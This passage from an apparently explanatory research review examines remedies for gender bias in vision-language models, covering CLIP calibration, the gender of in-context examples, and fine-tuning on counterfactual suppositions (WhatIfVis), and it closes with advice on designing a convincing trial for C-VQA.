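Values of λ from 0.6 to 0.8 worked well. The other scenes can come from photographs of places, other pictures in the same batch, or written descriptions.

One of the tests used COCO-GB, a set of COCO photographs with equal numbers of men and women in balanced settings, on which CLIP had to recognise the person's gender. These are the results for ViT-B/32, the smallest image encoder in the study:

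| Source of other scenes | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CLIP) | 83.2% | 89.2% | 6.0 |
| Photographs of places | 85.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| Other pictures in the batch | 85.4% | 88.6% | 3.2 |
| Written descriptions | 84.8% | 89.6% | 4.8 |

Photographs of places halved the gap. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on women and fell by 0.4 on men, so most of the narrowing came from higher accuracy on women. Written descriptions raised accuracy on both genders but closed less of the gap.

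The results depended heavily on the encoder, so a remedy that works on one model may widen the gap on another. With ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, written descriptions worked best and cut the gap from 6.2 points to 0.8, leaving women slightly ahead. The two larger encoders started with gaps of only 1.1 and 1.4 points, the second in women's favour. Three of the four rival methods that Peng and colleagues tested narrowed the gap with ViT-B/16 but widened it with ViT-B/32, in one case to 10.4 points.

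Adapting the calibration to C-VQA would take more work. The calibration adjusts CLIP's scores for a fixed list of categories, whereas a model such as LLaVA passes information about every image patch to a language model. The background may also contain what the question is about. If a woman is sitting at a desk and the question is how many laptops there would be with one more added, the model needs the patches that show the desk.

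### Changing the worked examples in the prompt

Changing the prompt is an option for people who can't change the model. Xiang and colleagues put two to eight worked examples before each task and varied the gender of the people in them. When the examples showed only one gender, models made more mistakes on the other. In the two-person pronoun test, for instance, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight examples of men, but for 9.7% after eight examples of women.

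Such examples can replace one bias with another. MiniCPM's error rate in the one-person pronoun test was 27.5 points higher for women without examples, but 27.2 points higher for men after eight examples of women. Captions shifted in the same direction, but by much less. Choosing examples that resembled the test picture was no better than using only examples of men, partly because the pool contained twice as many men as women.

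Visual question answering didn't show this effect. In the three models tested, the gap between errors on men and women varied by at most 1.82 points, whichever gender the examples showed. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the gender of the examples matters only when the output contains gendered words. The answers in C-VQA-Real contain no gendered words, so changing the gender of the examples would probably change the drop gap little. But Xiang and colleagues used questions without suppositions, so they didn't test whether examples with suppositions would help.

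Xiang and colleagues also replaced the photographs in the examples with AI-generated pictures, keeping the captions the same. They tested this only on captioning. In captions that mentioned gender, the gap shrank for three of the four models on average, but never by more than 0.9 points, and in some settings it grew slightly. Most models also mentioned gender less often.

The baseline was prompts with photographs of one gender, not prompts without examples. In Phi-3.5-vision, adding eight photographs of women had widened the gap over all captions from 0.09 to 2.14 points. The generated pictures therefore partly undid a bias that the photographs had introduced, which is less useful to someone who wasn't going to use examples.

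### Teaching models to follow suppositions

The remedies so far target gender or the background. Another approach is to train models to handle suppositions better, regardless of who is in the picture. The closest evidence comes from *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces WhatIfVis, a benchmark built from 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge.

One picture in the test shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and the question is what surrounds the tower. The model answers twice, first when told to consider only the image and then when told to ignore it. It gets credit only if it favours "desert" the first time and "cityscape" the second. A model that always follows the picture, or always relies on what it learned in training, scores zero. A second version of the test replaces the picture with a sentence describing the same scene.

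Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 1,136 examples, most of them about what surrounds or characterises something. They then tested the models on new examples of this kind and on four other subjects, which were colour, size, counting and weight. The table shows averages across all six models and all five subjects:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right, with a picture | 14.7% | 52.7% |
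| Both answers right, with a sentence | 43.4% | 86.3% |
| Follows the picture when asked to | 45.7% | 62.5% |
| Ignores the picture when asked to | 68.9% | 88.4% |
| Follows the sentence when asked to | 73.9% | 93.3% |

Models can evidently learn to answer as if a statement were true even when it contradicts their stored knowledge, and the skill carries over to subjects outside the training data. This is encouraging for C-VQA, where the model has to answer as if the TV were off or someone had taken off their goggles.

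But counting and weight improved least. Before fine-tuning, models got both answers right for only 2.8% of the counting pictures, and counting stayed well behind colour afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the questions in C-VQA-Real involve counting. Poor vision is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because when Li and colleagues rebuilt pictures of animals from three models' internal activity, people could still identify the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of them.

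WhatIfVis also tests a different skill, which is choosing between the picture and the text. The question "if 3 more people came" requires the model to combine them, by counting the people in the picture and adding the number in the text. A model that followed only the picture would answer 2, and one that followed only the text might answer 3.

The same limitation applies to a lighter remedy in the study, which adjusts the model's activity along a single learned direction to make it rely more on the picture or more on its own knowledge. This raised the share of pictures with both answers right from 14.7% to 37.7%, without any instruction in the prompt. But turning the model towards one source may not help with a question that needs both the picture and the text. Li and colleagues didn't split their results by gender or report how either remedy affected general benchmarks.

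### Why a smaller drop need not shrink the gap

Suppose that training on suppositions works and the accuracy drop shrinks for both genders. The drop gap could still stay the same or even grow. In the invented cases below, accuracy on the original questions is always 60% for both men and women:

| Effect of the remedy | Counterfactual accuracy, men | Counterfactual accuracy, women | Drop, men | Drop, women | Drop gap |
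|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 40% | 35% | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Same gain in points | 50% | 45% | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Both drops halved | 50% | 47.5% | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Larger gain for men | 55% | 47% | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Men get worse | 35% | 35% | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Halving the drop for both men and women would also halve the gap between them, but raising both groups' scores by the same number of points would leave it unchanged. Men could gain more than women if the training questions come from COCO photographs, which show more men than women. The remedy would then widen the gap, although women would still benefit.

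In the last row, the gap disappears without benefiting anyone. A positive gap shrinks if accuracy rises on counterfactual questions about women, which is the aim. It also shrinks if accuracy falls on original questions about women or on counterfactual questions about men. Higher accuracy on original questions about men shrinks it too, but does nothing for women.

### What a convincing trial would report

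A convincing trial would report all four accuracies before and after the remedy. It would also report the drop gap before and after, calculated on questions matched as described earlier, and the change in the gap, each with a confidence interval. Testing the same photographs both times would make the change easier to measure.

The trial would also have to show that the gap didn't close because accuracy on men fell. The researchers should decide in advance how large a fall they would accept, such as 2 points, and show that the confidence interval excludes a larger one. Finding no statistically significant fall isn't enough, since a small trial could easily miss one. They should apply this test to men's accuracy on both original and counterfactual questions, and also check that women's accuracy on original questions didn't fall.

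The existing photographs are too few for this. Suppose that a remedy changes whether the model is right on 20% of the counterfactual questions about men, with equal numbers of gains and losses. With 510 photographs of men, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is:

- 95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.20/510) = 3.9 points

The trial couldn't rule out a fall of almost 4 points, even though accuracy hadn't changed. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,900 photographs of men. The change in the drop gap would be even harder to measure. If the remedy also changed 10% of the results on original questions, independently and for both genders, the margin with the present photographs would be about 9 points.

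Fine-tuning on questions like those in C-VQA could also teach a model shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues designed most of the yes/no suppositions to reverse the answer, so a model could score well by giving the opposite answer whenever a question contains "if". The correct answer is also 0, 1 or 2 more often for indirect counting questions than for direct ones, so a model could improve its score by guessing a small number. The trial should therefore include questions whose suppositions leave the answer unchanged, such as "How many laptops would there be if the woman at the desk put on a hat?"

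A test of whether training on counterfactual questions reduces the bias should use photographs that are not in the training data. Training a second copy of the model on the same number of ordinary questions about the same training pictures would show whether any improvement came from the counterfactuals or from the extra training.
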